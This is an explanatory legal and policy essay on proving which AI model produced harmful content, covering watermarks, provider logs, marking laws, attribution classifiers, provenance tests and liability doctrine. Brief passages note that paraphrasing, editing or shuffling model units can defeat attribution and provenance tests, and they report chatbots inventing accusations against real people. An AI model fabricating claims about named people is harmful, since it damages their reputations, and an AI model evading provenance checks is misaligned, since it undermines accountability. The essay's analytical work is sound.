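American courts can order AI providers to hand over their logs. In May 2025, in a copyright lawsuit brought by news publishers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The judge later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

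The publishers already knew whom they were suing. If any of five models could have been used in a cyberattack, the victims would have to persuade a court to order searches at several companies, most of which had nothing to do with the attack. They would also have to act quickly, because providers delete many conversations on a schedule, and some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps none.

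An account in a provider's log may belong to a company rather than a person. If a health company builds a chatbot on another developer's model, the developer's log may show only the health company's account. The health company's own records would then be needed to identify the customer who received the answer. In the earlier example of a company that switched between two models without recording which one answered, the developers' logs could show which model it was.

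The table sets out what a court might get from each tool.

| Tool | What it can identify | Who has the key or record | How a court could get the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | The company | The AI company has the secret key | Order the company to test the text, or to let a neutral expert do so in confidence |
| Content Credential | The company, and sometimes the system, version and time | The record is in the file, and anyone can check it | Get the original file from the person who posted it or from the platform |
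| Provider log | The company, model and account | The AI company or a business that built on its model | Demand it from a defendant, or subpoena a company outside the case |

Giving the plaintiff the watermark key would be risky, because anyone with the key could make convincing forgeries. A test by a neutral expert avoids this risk and does not depend on the defendant's honesty.

### Why copies of open-weight models may not carry a mark

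Most text watermarks are part of the software that chooses words, not of the model's parameters. A company that runs a model as a service controls both, but people who download an open-weight model choose their own software, and the developer cannot make them use a version that adds the watermark.

A developer can instead train a model so that its parameters themselves produce a watermark. The first draft of the EU's code of practice suggested this for open-weight models, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The mark then comes with the download, so more copies should carry it. But people can train their copies further, and the developer can't check whether the mark is still there.

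A missing watermark can still be evidence of origin if the other models that could have written the text use reliable watermarks. Suppose five models are equally likely to have written an article, and only the fifth doesn't watermark its output. If the detectors for the other four would each catch 98.4% of their model's articles and none finds a watermark, the probability that the fifth model wrote the article rises from 20% to 94%. If someone edited the article so heavily that each detector would catch only half of such texts, the probability rises only to 33%, and each of the other four models still has a probability of about 17%.

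On the first set of figures, the article's victim could meet the more-likely-than-not standard even if the responsible model left no mark. But the argument works only if the list of candidate models is complete. If ten unmarked models could have written the article, the missing marks would not show which of them did, and identifying it would require other methods.

### What the marking laws require

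Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, gave companies until December 2, 2026 to comply for systems already on the market, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker, reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

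The mark only has to show that the content is artificial. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2026), the rule focuses on how the content was made, "not on who created the content". Companies don't have to keep a full history of a file's origin and changes. Source code is exempt, so the rule would not help trace malicious code in the cyberattack example. The Commission also treats AI translation as minor editing that needs no mark, although Claude marks its translations anyway.

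Under the guidelines, a company that publishes a finished open-source system, such as a free chatbot, must mark its output. A company that publishes only an open-source model for others to build on has no such duty, though the Commission encourages it to add a mark. In its comments on a draft of the code, WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works on video evidence, had asked for stronger rules on open-weight models and on recording where content came from.

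The European Commission's final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act. According to Anthropic, about 190 companies and organizations had signed by August. The code calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Logging and more detailed information about origin are optional.

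The European marks may identify the company in practice, although the law requires only evidence that AI was involved. If Anthropic's key matches a text and the others do not, the match points to Claude. At present, somebody with an unknown text has to try each company's detector. By February 2, 2027, signatories must either route such requests to the right detector or add a public signal showing which detector to use, so that a plaintiff would not have to guess which company to ask.

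The guidelines also require companies to make detection available to people who may see the content. On that reading, the heart patient could ask for access to a detector himself if he lived in the EU. Anthropic's preview still limits text detection to selected organizations.

The *California AI Transparency Act* requires much more detail. The hidden mark must include the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible and reasonable. A company might be able to match the identifier to a log entry. The duty began on August 2, 2026, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and applies to systems with more than a million monthly users. It covers only images, video and audio, so it does not apply to false articles.

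Companies that license their systems to others must require them to keep the marking function. If a company learns that a licensee has disabled it, the company must revoke the license within 96 hours, TechInformed reports. The risk of losing the license gives business customers a good reason to comply. It does little to deter an anonymous user with a downloaded copy, because the model will keep running after the license ends.

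A 2025 amendment will require large platforms to show users the origin data attached to a file, including the system's name, according to CalMatters' *AB 853*. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and should reduce the loss of credentials after reposting, which is the biggest practical weakness of signed metadata.

China's labeling rules, which took effect on September 1, 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI content and hidden labels in file metadata. The hidden label must contain the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. They also cover text, but the metadata is lost when someone copies words out of a document.

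| Rule | Start date | Covers text? | Must the hidden mark identify the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 50(2) | August 2, 2026 (December 2 for older systems) | Yes | No |
| California AI Transparency Act | August 2, 2026 | No | Yes, along with the system and version |
| China's labeling rules | September 1, 2025 | Yes | Yes, by name or code |

The EU, California and China also treat users' identities differently. The European Commission wants marking and detection tools to avoid processing information about the content's creator, and to delete other personal data once detection is finished. California generally bars companies from keeping personal data when people use their detection tools. In China, a provider may supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labeling, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months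 of who received it. The Chinese record would be the most useful to a victim trying to find the person behind a false article, but it also makes it easier for the state to identify anonymous critics.

None of these laws requires a company that fails to mark its content to pay the victim. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act*, and only public lawyers such as the attorney general can sue for it. A legislature that wanted marks to serve as evidence in private suits could, in the spirit of Page's model market share statute, require companies to mark text, keep searchable logs until victims' deadline to sue has passed, and run a test whenever a court asks.

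## Identifying a model from unmarked output, and turning samples into shares

Many false articles will carry no watermark, and the logs that could trace them may be gone. An expert could still try to recognize the model from its writing. Other tests compare models to check whether one was adapted from another. That matters if a patient knows which chatbot gave her dangerous advice, but the startup behind it has no money and won't say whose model it adapted.

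### Recognizing a model by its writing

Current AI models are very good at identifying which company's model wrote a text when the company is one of the three largest American developers. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested several models by giving them one text at a time and asking which model had written it, without a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for about 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

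The models' explanations for their answers cited small habits. OpenAI's models hedge their claims and leave out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Google's Gemini invents named sources for news stories. An editor applying a house style could remove the punctuation habits without meaning to hide anything.

Results for the other eight companies were much worse. The best detector, Claude Fable 5.2, identified the right company only 35% of the time. It identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, so this method, like a text watermark, can identify a company at best.

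The three best detectors misattributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. One possible reason is distillation (training a model on another model's output). Anthropic has accused both companies of distilling Claude. A court that trusted these detectors could blame Anthropic for articles written by its competitors' models.

Researchers also build classifiers specifically for this task. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained one called ATLAS to choose among five families of models: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. It works like this:

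1. The researchers take an ordinary language model and train five small add-ons for it, each on text from one family.
2. For every token in a disputed text, the software calculates how probable the token is with each add-on.
3. It compares these probabilities in pairs and caps each ratio at 1. If a token has a probability of 20% with the Claude add-on and 10% with the GPT one, Claude's ratio is 2, which counts as 1, and GPT's is 0.5. The cap keeps a few unusual tokens from deciding the result.
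4. It averages the scores over the whole text and picks the family with the highest average.

On texts of roughly 90 to 220 words, ATLAS was right 99.7% of the time when it had trained on the same model versions and the same kinds of writing. Its accuracy was 98.0% on new kinds of writing, 84.3% on newer versions of the models, and 74.3% when both were new. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A lawsuit could easily resemble the hardest test, because the article may be about an unusual subject and come from a model released after the classifier was trained. An expert could retrain the classifier on newer models, but only if she can still get samples of their writing.

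Short and edited texts are even harder to attribute. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier on eight models from different families. Its accuracy fell from 81% to 56% after the researchers had another model paraphrase the answers and then removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. On 50-word excerpts of these altered answers, it was right 22% to 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

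Accuracy also depended on what the user had asked for. On unaltered output, it was 95% for arguments and advice but 36% when the models had rewritten a text supplied to them. If someone asks a model to put a false claim into an existing news report, the result may therefore be hard to trace to that model.

Image classifiers have similar limits. One in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) chose correctly among 17 known generators 95.8% of the time. But it attributed images from some modified generators to a known, related generator with high confidence, so it could point to the original developer of a model that someone else had altered. *Face-trace* (2026) proposes setting aside face images from unfamiliar generators and sorting them into groups. This might show that one unknown generator made hundreds of fake portraits, but not who developed that generator.

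### One match among many suspects

Even an accurate classifier can mislead a court about a single article. Suppose it correctly attributes 95% of model A's articles to A, and wrongly attributes 5% of other models' articles to A. If A generated 20 of 1,000 false articles about a medicine, the classifier will flag 19 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980. Only 28% of the flagged articles are A's, so a match alone falls well below the more-likely-than-not standard.

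The same match would be much stronger evidence if only two models could have produced the output. In the earlier example of the health company that used two developers' models, there was a 60% chance that the first developer's model had given the dangerous advice. If the developers' logs are gone too, a match to that model using this classifier would raise the probability to 97%. But a chatbot's answer may be short, so the expert would have to show that the 95% and 5% rates hold for short answers.

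Several articles from one source can also help. If the same model wrote two of the 1,000 articles and both match A, the probability that A wrote them rises from 28% to 88%, assuming the classifier's errors on the two articles are independent.

The Kimi K3 results show why that assumption can fail. Suppose Claude wrote 10% of the false articles, Kimi K3 wrote 30%, and the rest came from models that the detector never mistakes for Claude. The detector attributes 98% of Claude's articles and 90% of Kimi K3's to Claude, so only 27% of the articles it attributes to Claude are actually Claude's. Even if it attributes ten articles from one source to Claude, the probability that Claude wrote them is only 44%, because ten articles by Kimi K3 would often get the same result.

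### Testing whether one model descends from another

The strongest tests of ancestry compare two models' parameters. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the many units in each layer, whose order doesn't affect the model's answers. The random starting values largely determine which unit ends up doing what. If somebody trains a copy of the model further, unit 17 in the copy will still resemble unit 17 in the original. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the two have the same position. In independently trained models, they would have the same position only by chance.

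This produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were unrelated. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had trained on another 750 billion tokens after its developer copied it. The researchers also confirmed that a leaked model from Mistral descended from Meta's Llama 2. Shuffling a model's units can defeat the basic test. A second version withstood shuffling in experiments, but it doesn't give exact p-values.

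A startup that offers only a chatbot may refuse to hand over its model's parameters. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) designed a test of whether one model was derived from another that needs only the models' answers. It gives the suspect model, a possible parent and a set of unrelated models the same random prompts, and counts how often each model's first token matches the suspect's. The test identifies the possible parent as the source only if it matches the suspect significantly more often than every unrelated model does.

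Suppose the startup's chatbot agrees with model A on 700 of 1,000 prompts, and with the most similar unrelated model on 450. The difference is about 11 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But two medical chatbots could also agree unusually often because they were trained on the same textbooks, so the unrelated models should include other medical chatbots.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models. Between 90% and 95% of the links that the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real links. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports a later trial in which the test found 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. The models in the original study had at most 4 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models. Both this test and *Stemma* (2026), a newer test that relies on the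 suspect model's answers, assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade them.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used the order of a model's training data to identify its descendants. Models predict recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. If the startup's model also predicts the later examples in A's training better, it probably descends from A. An unrelated model should show no such pattern, because developers shuffle their data. Tests on more than 40 descendants of open models gave p-values of at most about one in 100 million for all but six.

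They also tried to link text to a model without access to the model that wrote it. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens, far more than even a long article contains. Another needed only a few hundred, but it required repeating the last part of A's training several times with the data in a different order. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model, the median p-value was about 0.001, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or higher.

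Usually only the developer knows the order of A's training data, so an injured person would need the developer's cooperation or a court order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of just part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check the result.

Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent because it copies another model's behavior without inheriting its parameters. This distinction could matter in court, because a developer that publishes a model's parameters can expect people to adapt them, while a developer whose competitor secretly trains on its chatbot's answers has done much less to make the new model possible.

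ATLAS identified the model behind every distilled model that Ko and colleagues tested. A search through many models, however, will produce false accusations. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a test for distillation that, at a 5% threshold, falsely flagged about 5% of unrelated models, as it should. A company that screened 200 unrelated models at this threshold would accuse about ten of them. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to control this error when there are many possible parent models.

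### How a court would judge the expert

In American federal courts and many state courts, the judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear about. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether experts in the field accept it. They also consider its error rate and the standards for applying it.

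*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) argues that AI-text detectors would struggle to meet this test. That now looks too pessimistic for deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a long English text. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged only one of 9,687 human-written documents as AI-written.

The error rate for naming the model, by contrast, depends heavily on the circumstances. An expert who cites ATLAS's 99.7% accuracy in a case about a new model and an unfamiliar subject should expect the other side to cite its lower figure of 74.3%. A judge should ask for the error rate on texts of similar length, subject and degree of editing, written by models available when the article appeared. As with missing watermarks, the list of candidate models also has to be complete. Modarres and colleagues tested their classifier only on models it was trained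 to recognize, and they warn against using it as the sole basis for decisions about individuals.

A commercial chatbot would be awkward to use as evidence of which model wrote a text, even if it is accurate. If Claude attributes an article to an OpenAI model, OpenAI can object that a competitor built the tool. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) points out that courts often know little about the private data behind AI tools, which makes the tools' reliability hard to assess. Anthropic might also withdraw the model before the other side can repeat the test. A classifier with public code and test data avoids most of these problems.

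Judges would probably be most willing to admit a comparison of two models' parameters, since it can produce an exact p-value and both sides can repeat it. A style match between two known candidate models also has a reasonable chance of being admitted if the expert has tested similar texts. A match from an open-ended list of candidates is much weaker evidence, and a judge might well exclude it. Judges have little precedent to follow. Even for watermarks, which can give clearer results, *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) notes that courts have no established framework.

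### Estimating a developer's share of the harmful content

Estimating each model's share of a large body of content is a more promising use of these tools, because an expert can correct for the classifier's average errors without knowing which articles it got wrong. Suppose she takes a random sample of 10,000 false articles about a medicine, and a classifier attributes 9% of them to model A. In tests, it recognized 60% of A's articles (the detection rate) and wrongly attributed 1% of other articles to A (the false-alarm rate). The flagged articles are a mixture of the two:

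flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With these figures, A's share is (9 − 1) / (60 − 1), or about 13.6%. A wrote about 1,356 of the articles. The classifier flagged 900 articles, correctly identifying 814 of A's and wrongly including 86 others.

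The error rates have to come from texts like those in the sample. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) used this correction in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* to estimate how many scientific papers had AI-written abstracts. They ran one of their detection methods on computer science papers from before ChatGPT became popular, when nearly every positive result would be a false alarm. The method estimated that AI had written 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers. They subtracted these false alarms from later results but assumed that the method missed no AI text, so their estimates are too low if it did miss some.

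In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. They used a sample of more than 5 million pages and corrected for both false alarms and missed AI text. They had set their main detector to a false-alarm rate of 1% on test texts, but on real pages from before 2022 the rate was 4.5% for English pages and 28.5% for pages that mixed English with another language. The detector caught roughly 72% of AI text in English and about 36% in other languages.

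The table shows how much errors of this size could change A's estimated share.

| Flagged share | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | A's estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1% | 60% | 13.6% |
| 9% | 4.5% | 60% | 8.1% |
| 9% | 1% | 36% | 22.9% |

A larger sample would not fix this. With 10,000 articles, random variation moves the 13.6% estimate by only about one percentage point either way, far less than a mistaken error rate does.

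A court could borrow the idea of checking the classifier against older texts. Model A cannot have written anything published before it existed, so any earlier article that the classifier attributes to A is a false alarm. But this check doesn't measure false alarms caused by models released later. If a new competitor writes like A, the false-alarm rate will rise for new articles but stay the same for the older texts.

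The correction also becomes very unstable when two models are hard to tell apart. Suppose an expert knows that either Claude or Kimi K3 wrote each of 1,000 articles, and the detector attributes to Claude 98% of the articles Claude wrote and 90% of those Kimi K3 wrote. If it attributes 920 of the articles to Claude, Claude's share is (92 − 90) / (98 − 90), or 25%. If it attributes 940 to Claude, the share is 50%, so a difference of 20 articles would double what Anthropic owes.

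A second classifier may add less evidence than it seems to. Visokay and colleagues left one detector out of their estimate because it tended to miss the same AI texts as another detector from the same company. Two experts whose classifiers share a training method could likewise agree because the classifiers make the same mistakes.

Despite these problems, a measured share of the harmful articles could be better evidence than a market share. It reflects how much people used each model and how often the model produced this kind of falsehood, so a court would not need to weight market shares by risk. It can also include articles from private copies of open-weight models, for which no usage records exist. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could use one of their text-only tests to estimate how much of the text on a social media platform comes from the developer's model.

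### Which articles to sample

A biased sample can give the wrong share even if the classifier makes no mistakes. Fact-checkers tend to collect falsehoods that have spread widely, and a plaintiff's lawyer might search for phrases that one company's model often produces. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the web's least connected sites but only 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones. They sampled the two groups at different rates, then weighted the results to match the web as a whole. An expert in a lawsuit would have to weight her sample in a similar way and explain how she chose the articles.

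She would also have to decide whether to count articles or readers. Suppose obscure sites publish 90% of the false articles but get 10% of the readers. If A wrote 20% of the articles on obscure sites and 5% of those on popular sites, its share is 18.5% by articles and 6.5% by readers, assuming its articles are as widely read as others on the same sites. The share by readers probably reflects the harm better, but platforms hold much of the data needed to calculate it.

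### The penalty for marking output well

Developers that watermark their output could pay for damage caused by the models of those that do not. Suppose models A and B each wrote 2,000 false articles, which together caused $1 million of damage. A's watermark lets investigators identify 95% of its articles, or 1,900. B has no watermark, and a style classifier finds only 40% of its articles, or 800. If a court split the damage in proportion to the number of articles identified from each model, A's developer would pay about $704,000 and B's about $296,000. A's developer could reduce its share by removing the watermark.

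Dividing each count by its own detection rate solves this, since 1,900 / 0.95 and 800 / 0.40 both equal 2,000. But B's rate is harder to measure because it depends on how people edit the articles. If the expert estimated that rate at 60%, B would appear to have written only 1,333 articles, and A's developer would still pay $600,000.

A legislature could give developers a reason to mark their output by making those that don't liable for articles whose source can't be identified. Washington State similarly makes drug companies that have not proved their market shares pay the rest of the damages. But a careful developer that doesn't watermark its output might then have to pay for articles that came from anonymous copies of another developer's model.

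### From origin to effect

Even if the sampling and error rates were perfect, and A's articles accounted for 13.6% of the times people read the false claim about the medicine, a court would still need to know how many people stopped taking the medicine because of what they read. If 2% of 100,000 readers stopped, and 1.5% of similar people who never saw the claim also stopped, the articles probably caused about 500 readers to stop. If A's articles were as persuasive as the others, A's share would be 68 people. The figure of 500 comes from comparing patients, and can't be obtained from a watermark, log or classifier. As with the rejected job applicants, nobody could tell which 500 of the 2,000 readers who stopped did so because of the articles.

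The same gap exists for votes and jobs. Proving that a particular model wrote a fake quotation from a candidate doesn't prove that anybody voted differently. A classifier might show that a retailer's product descriptions now come from Claude. But the retailer may have dismissed its copywriters because sales had fallen, or it may have first replaced them with another company's model.

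## Synthetic misinformation: who was harmed, by what, and who could sue

A plaintiff who can prove which model generated a false article still needs an injury that the law recognizes. Misinformation can damage the reputation of somebody it names, lead people who act on it to lose money or harm their health, or leave a community less able to tell what is true. American law has a well-established remedy for damaged reputations but almost none for the general loss of reliable information, which is probably what most worries people about AI and misinformation.

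### A false statement about a named person

A person can sue for defamation over a false statement that harms her reputation. She must show that the statement was about her, that it reached someone else, and that the defendant was at fault. A private person usually has to prove only carelessness. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the First Amendment requires public officials to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

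Defamation law avoids much of the difficulty of diffuse harm because it treats each false article as a separate wrong. If 50 articles accuse a woman of theft and she can trace only one, she can sue over that one, though she may struggle to show how much of the damage it did.

Chatbots sometimes invent accusations against real people without being asked to. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) reports that an early version of ChatGPT said a court had found Lemley, a law professor, liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley had only written about the subject. People who are falsely accused can still lose in court, as a radio host did in Georgia in May 2025. In his case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed it, ChatGPT had warned that it could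 make mistakes, and the host had not shown that OpenAI was careless.

A claim against the developer is even harder when a user asked for the falsehood. During the 2026 race for a US Senate seat in Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign ran an ad with an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the fake Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender. Talarico knows who ran the ad, and the campaign knew that he never gave the speech, though it might argue that viewers would recognize satire. The developer of the video model may have known nothing about the ad. Talarico also could not claim that the ad cost him the election, because he won the seat (Javaid, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026).

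### Money or health lost by believing a falsehood

Someone who loses money by believing a lie can sue the person who told it for fraud, if they can find that person. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that offered Indonesian men a fake dating service. Ads led the men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human scammers then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing them to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers' messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

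The men have a good claim against the scammers, whom they will probably never find, and a weak one against OpenAI. Negligence law gives little protection against purely financial loss, and someone who helps a fraud is generally liable only if they knew about it. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) points to a Supreme Court case in which families of terrorism victims sued Twitter for failing to keep terrorists off its service. The Court rejected the claim because it rested mostly on Twitter's failure to act.

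The rule on financial loss doesn't bar claims for physical injury, but a publisher may still not be liable when false information causes one. Tone, who writes for the free speech group FIRE, relies on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. In 1988 two people ate mushrooms that an encyclopedia had identified as safe, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Other courts have rejected similar claims over nursing textbooks and a book on metalsmithing.

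As in the EU, people who get dangerous advice directly from a chatbot may have a better claim than those who read it in an article. Tone accepts that a chatbot differs somewhat from a book because it responds to the user at length, and cites a tracker of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. One was Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the suit continue and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

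### The loss of reliable public information

False articles can also harm people who never believe them. Travis Ridout, a political scientist who studies campaign ads, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to stop believing anything, which would make it hard to vote based on facts.

A single voter could not sue over this in federal court, because her injury is no different from everyone else's. A state or city might sue for public nuisance, but it would have to persuade a court that the public has a right to accurate information.

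The First Amendment is a further barrier. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Four of the six justices concluded that a false statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. The other two applied a less demanding test and thought a narrower law might be valid. In 2013 Congress passed a narrower law that covers people who lie about medals to get money or another tangible benefit.

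*Alvarez* leaves defamation and fraud law in place because those claims require a recognized harm to a particular person. But it makes a general duty not to spread falsehoods very hard to defend.

### How much people publish and how much others see

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve articles about the conflict between the US and Iran, as Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but its follower count doesn't show how many people read the articles. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, which got few likes, views or replies.

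The Russian operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. But AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), and they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In the campaign with the widest reach, they said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured a controversial nationalist. This eventually drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament. A plaintiff would find it hard to blame the deception on a model's text, because it depended mainly on people pretending to be officials.

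Linking a campaign to ChatGPT also doesn't prove that ChatGPT wrote all of its material. In August 2026, OpenAI described another Russian campaign that used ChatGPT to write comments promoting a supposed research institute. OpenAI's models had not written the articles on the institute's website, many of which were copies of real academic work.

The number of posts is a poor guide to how many people saw them. In OpenAI's February 2026 cases, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The posting account's popularity seemed to affect views more than the use of AI did.

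The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, found that by October 11, 2026, campaigns had spent more than $137 million on 220 video ads made at least partly with AI, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 elections. More than 70% of the videos didn't disclose the use of AI. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives a later total of $187 million and says that Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the ads.

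These totals probably understate AI use, because researchers would have missed some ads. They found the ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own monitoring, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The totals also include ads that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, so they overstate misinformation. They don't show how many voters saw a false claim or believed it. Javaid describes heavy Republican losses, but the party might have lost by more without the ads.

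### What the persuasion experiments found

Experiments are better evidence of changed beliefs, because researchers can compare people who received a message with similar people who did not. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The difference was 2.94 points on a 100-point scale, so the message alone must have shifted opinions by about 7 points, which is the more relevant figure for a case about articles. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

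The techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. One technique used software to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. It raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. A propagandist turned away by the big companies could therefore get similar results from a private copy of the small model.

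These were political opinions, which are rarely simply true or false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of factual beliefs in which talking to an AI system shifted people's answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for talking to another person.

The effects were much smaller when people used a chatbot for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation. Support for a payment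 of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point in the first group, which could easily be chance, and by 21 points in the second.

One reason is that 40% of the first group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to make one more likely. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, their opinions shifted by about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still small.

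A plaintiff who became ill also has to show that a falsehood changed what she did. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Talking to an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, so an expert cannot simply infer a change in behavior from a change in belief. Signing a petition is also much easier than giving up a medicine, and the participants were paid to take part.

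| Evidence | Did people see the content? | Did it change beliefs or actions? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's account of the Russian and Iranian campaigns | Some did, but the number is unknown | Not measured, though some officials responded |
| Spending on AI-made midterm ads | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, because researchers showed it to them | Beliefs |
| Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion | About 60% did | Beliefs, very slightly |
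| Velez and colleagues, open persuasion | Yes, because researchers arranged it | Beliefs |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Yes, because researchers arranged it | Both |

None of these experiments tested false articles that people came across on their own. They can support an expert's claim that AI-written text can persuade people, but not an estimate of how many readers a particular set of articles misled.

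### What stands between the model and the injury

Section 230, which Meta and YouTube raised in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, generally protects a website that hosts a user's false article, but not the user who wrote it. Courts have not settled whether it protects the developer of a model used to write the article.

The law denies protection to anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. That seems to describe a developer whose model invents a test result. The developer has a better defense if the user supplied the false result and the model only corrected the grammar. Provider logs may show whether the falsehood came from the user or the model. Henderson and colleagues argue that whether the law protects a developer depends on technical details, such as whether the system quotes existing pages or composes its own text. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice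 Gorsuch suggested that the law might not cover AI-generated content, but the Court did not decide the question.

Several people also handle an article before it harms anyone. NPR notes that the Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented Iranian journalists, and a developer could argue that the outlet's editors were responsible for spreading them. In tort law, a later person's choice usually doesn't excuse an earlier wrongdoer who could have foreseen it. Someone who orders a false article wants readers to believe it, so he would have trouble using their belief as a defense. A developer has a stronger argument if it had no reason to expect that the article would deceive anyone.

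Platforms' own choices can defeat a federal lawsuit, as they did in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing. The platforms had started removing such posts before much of the alleged pressure, and they often used their own judgment. Each plaintiff therefore had to connect the removal of particular posts to a particular official's pressure on the platform that removed them.

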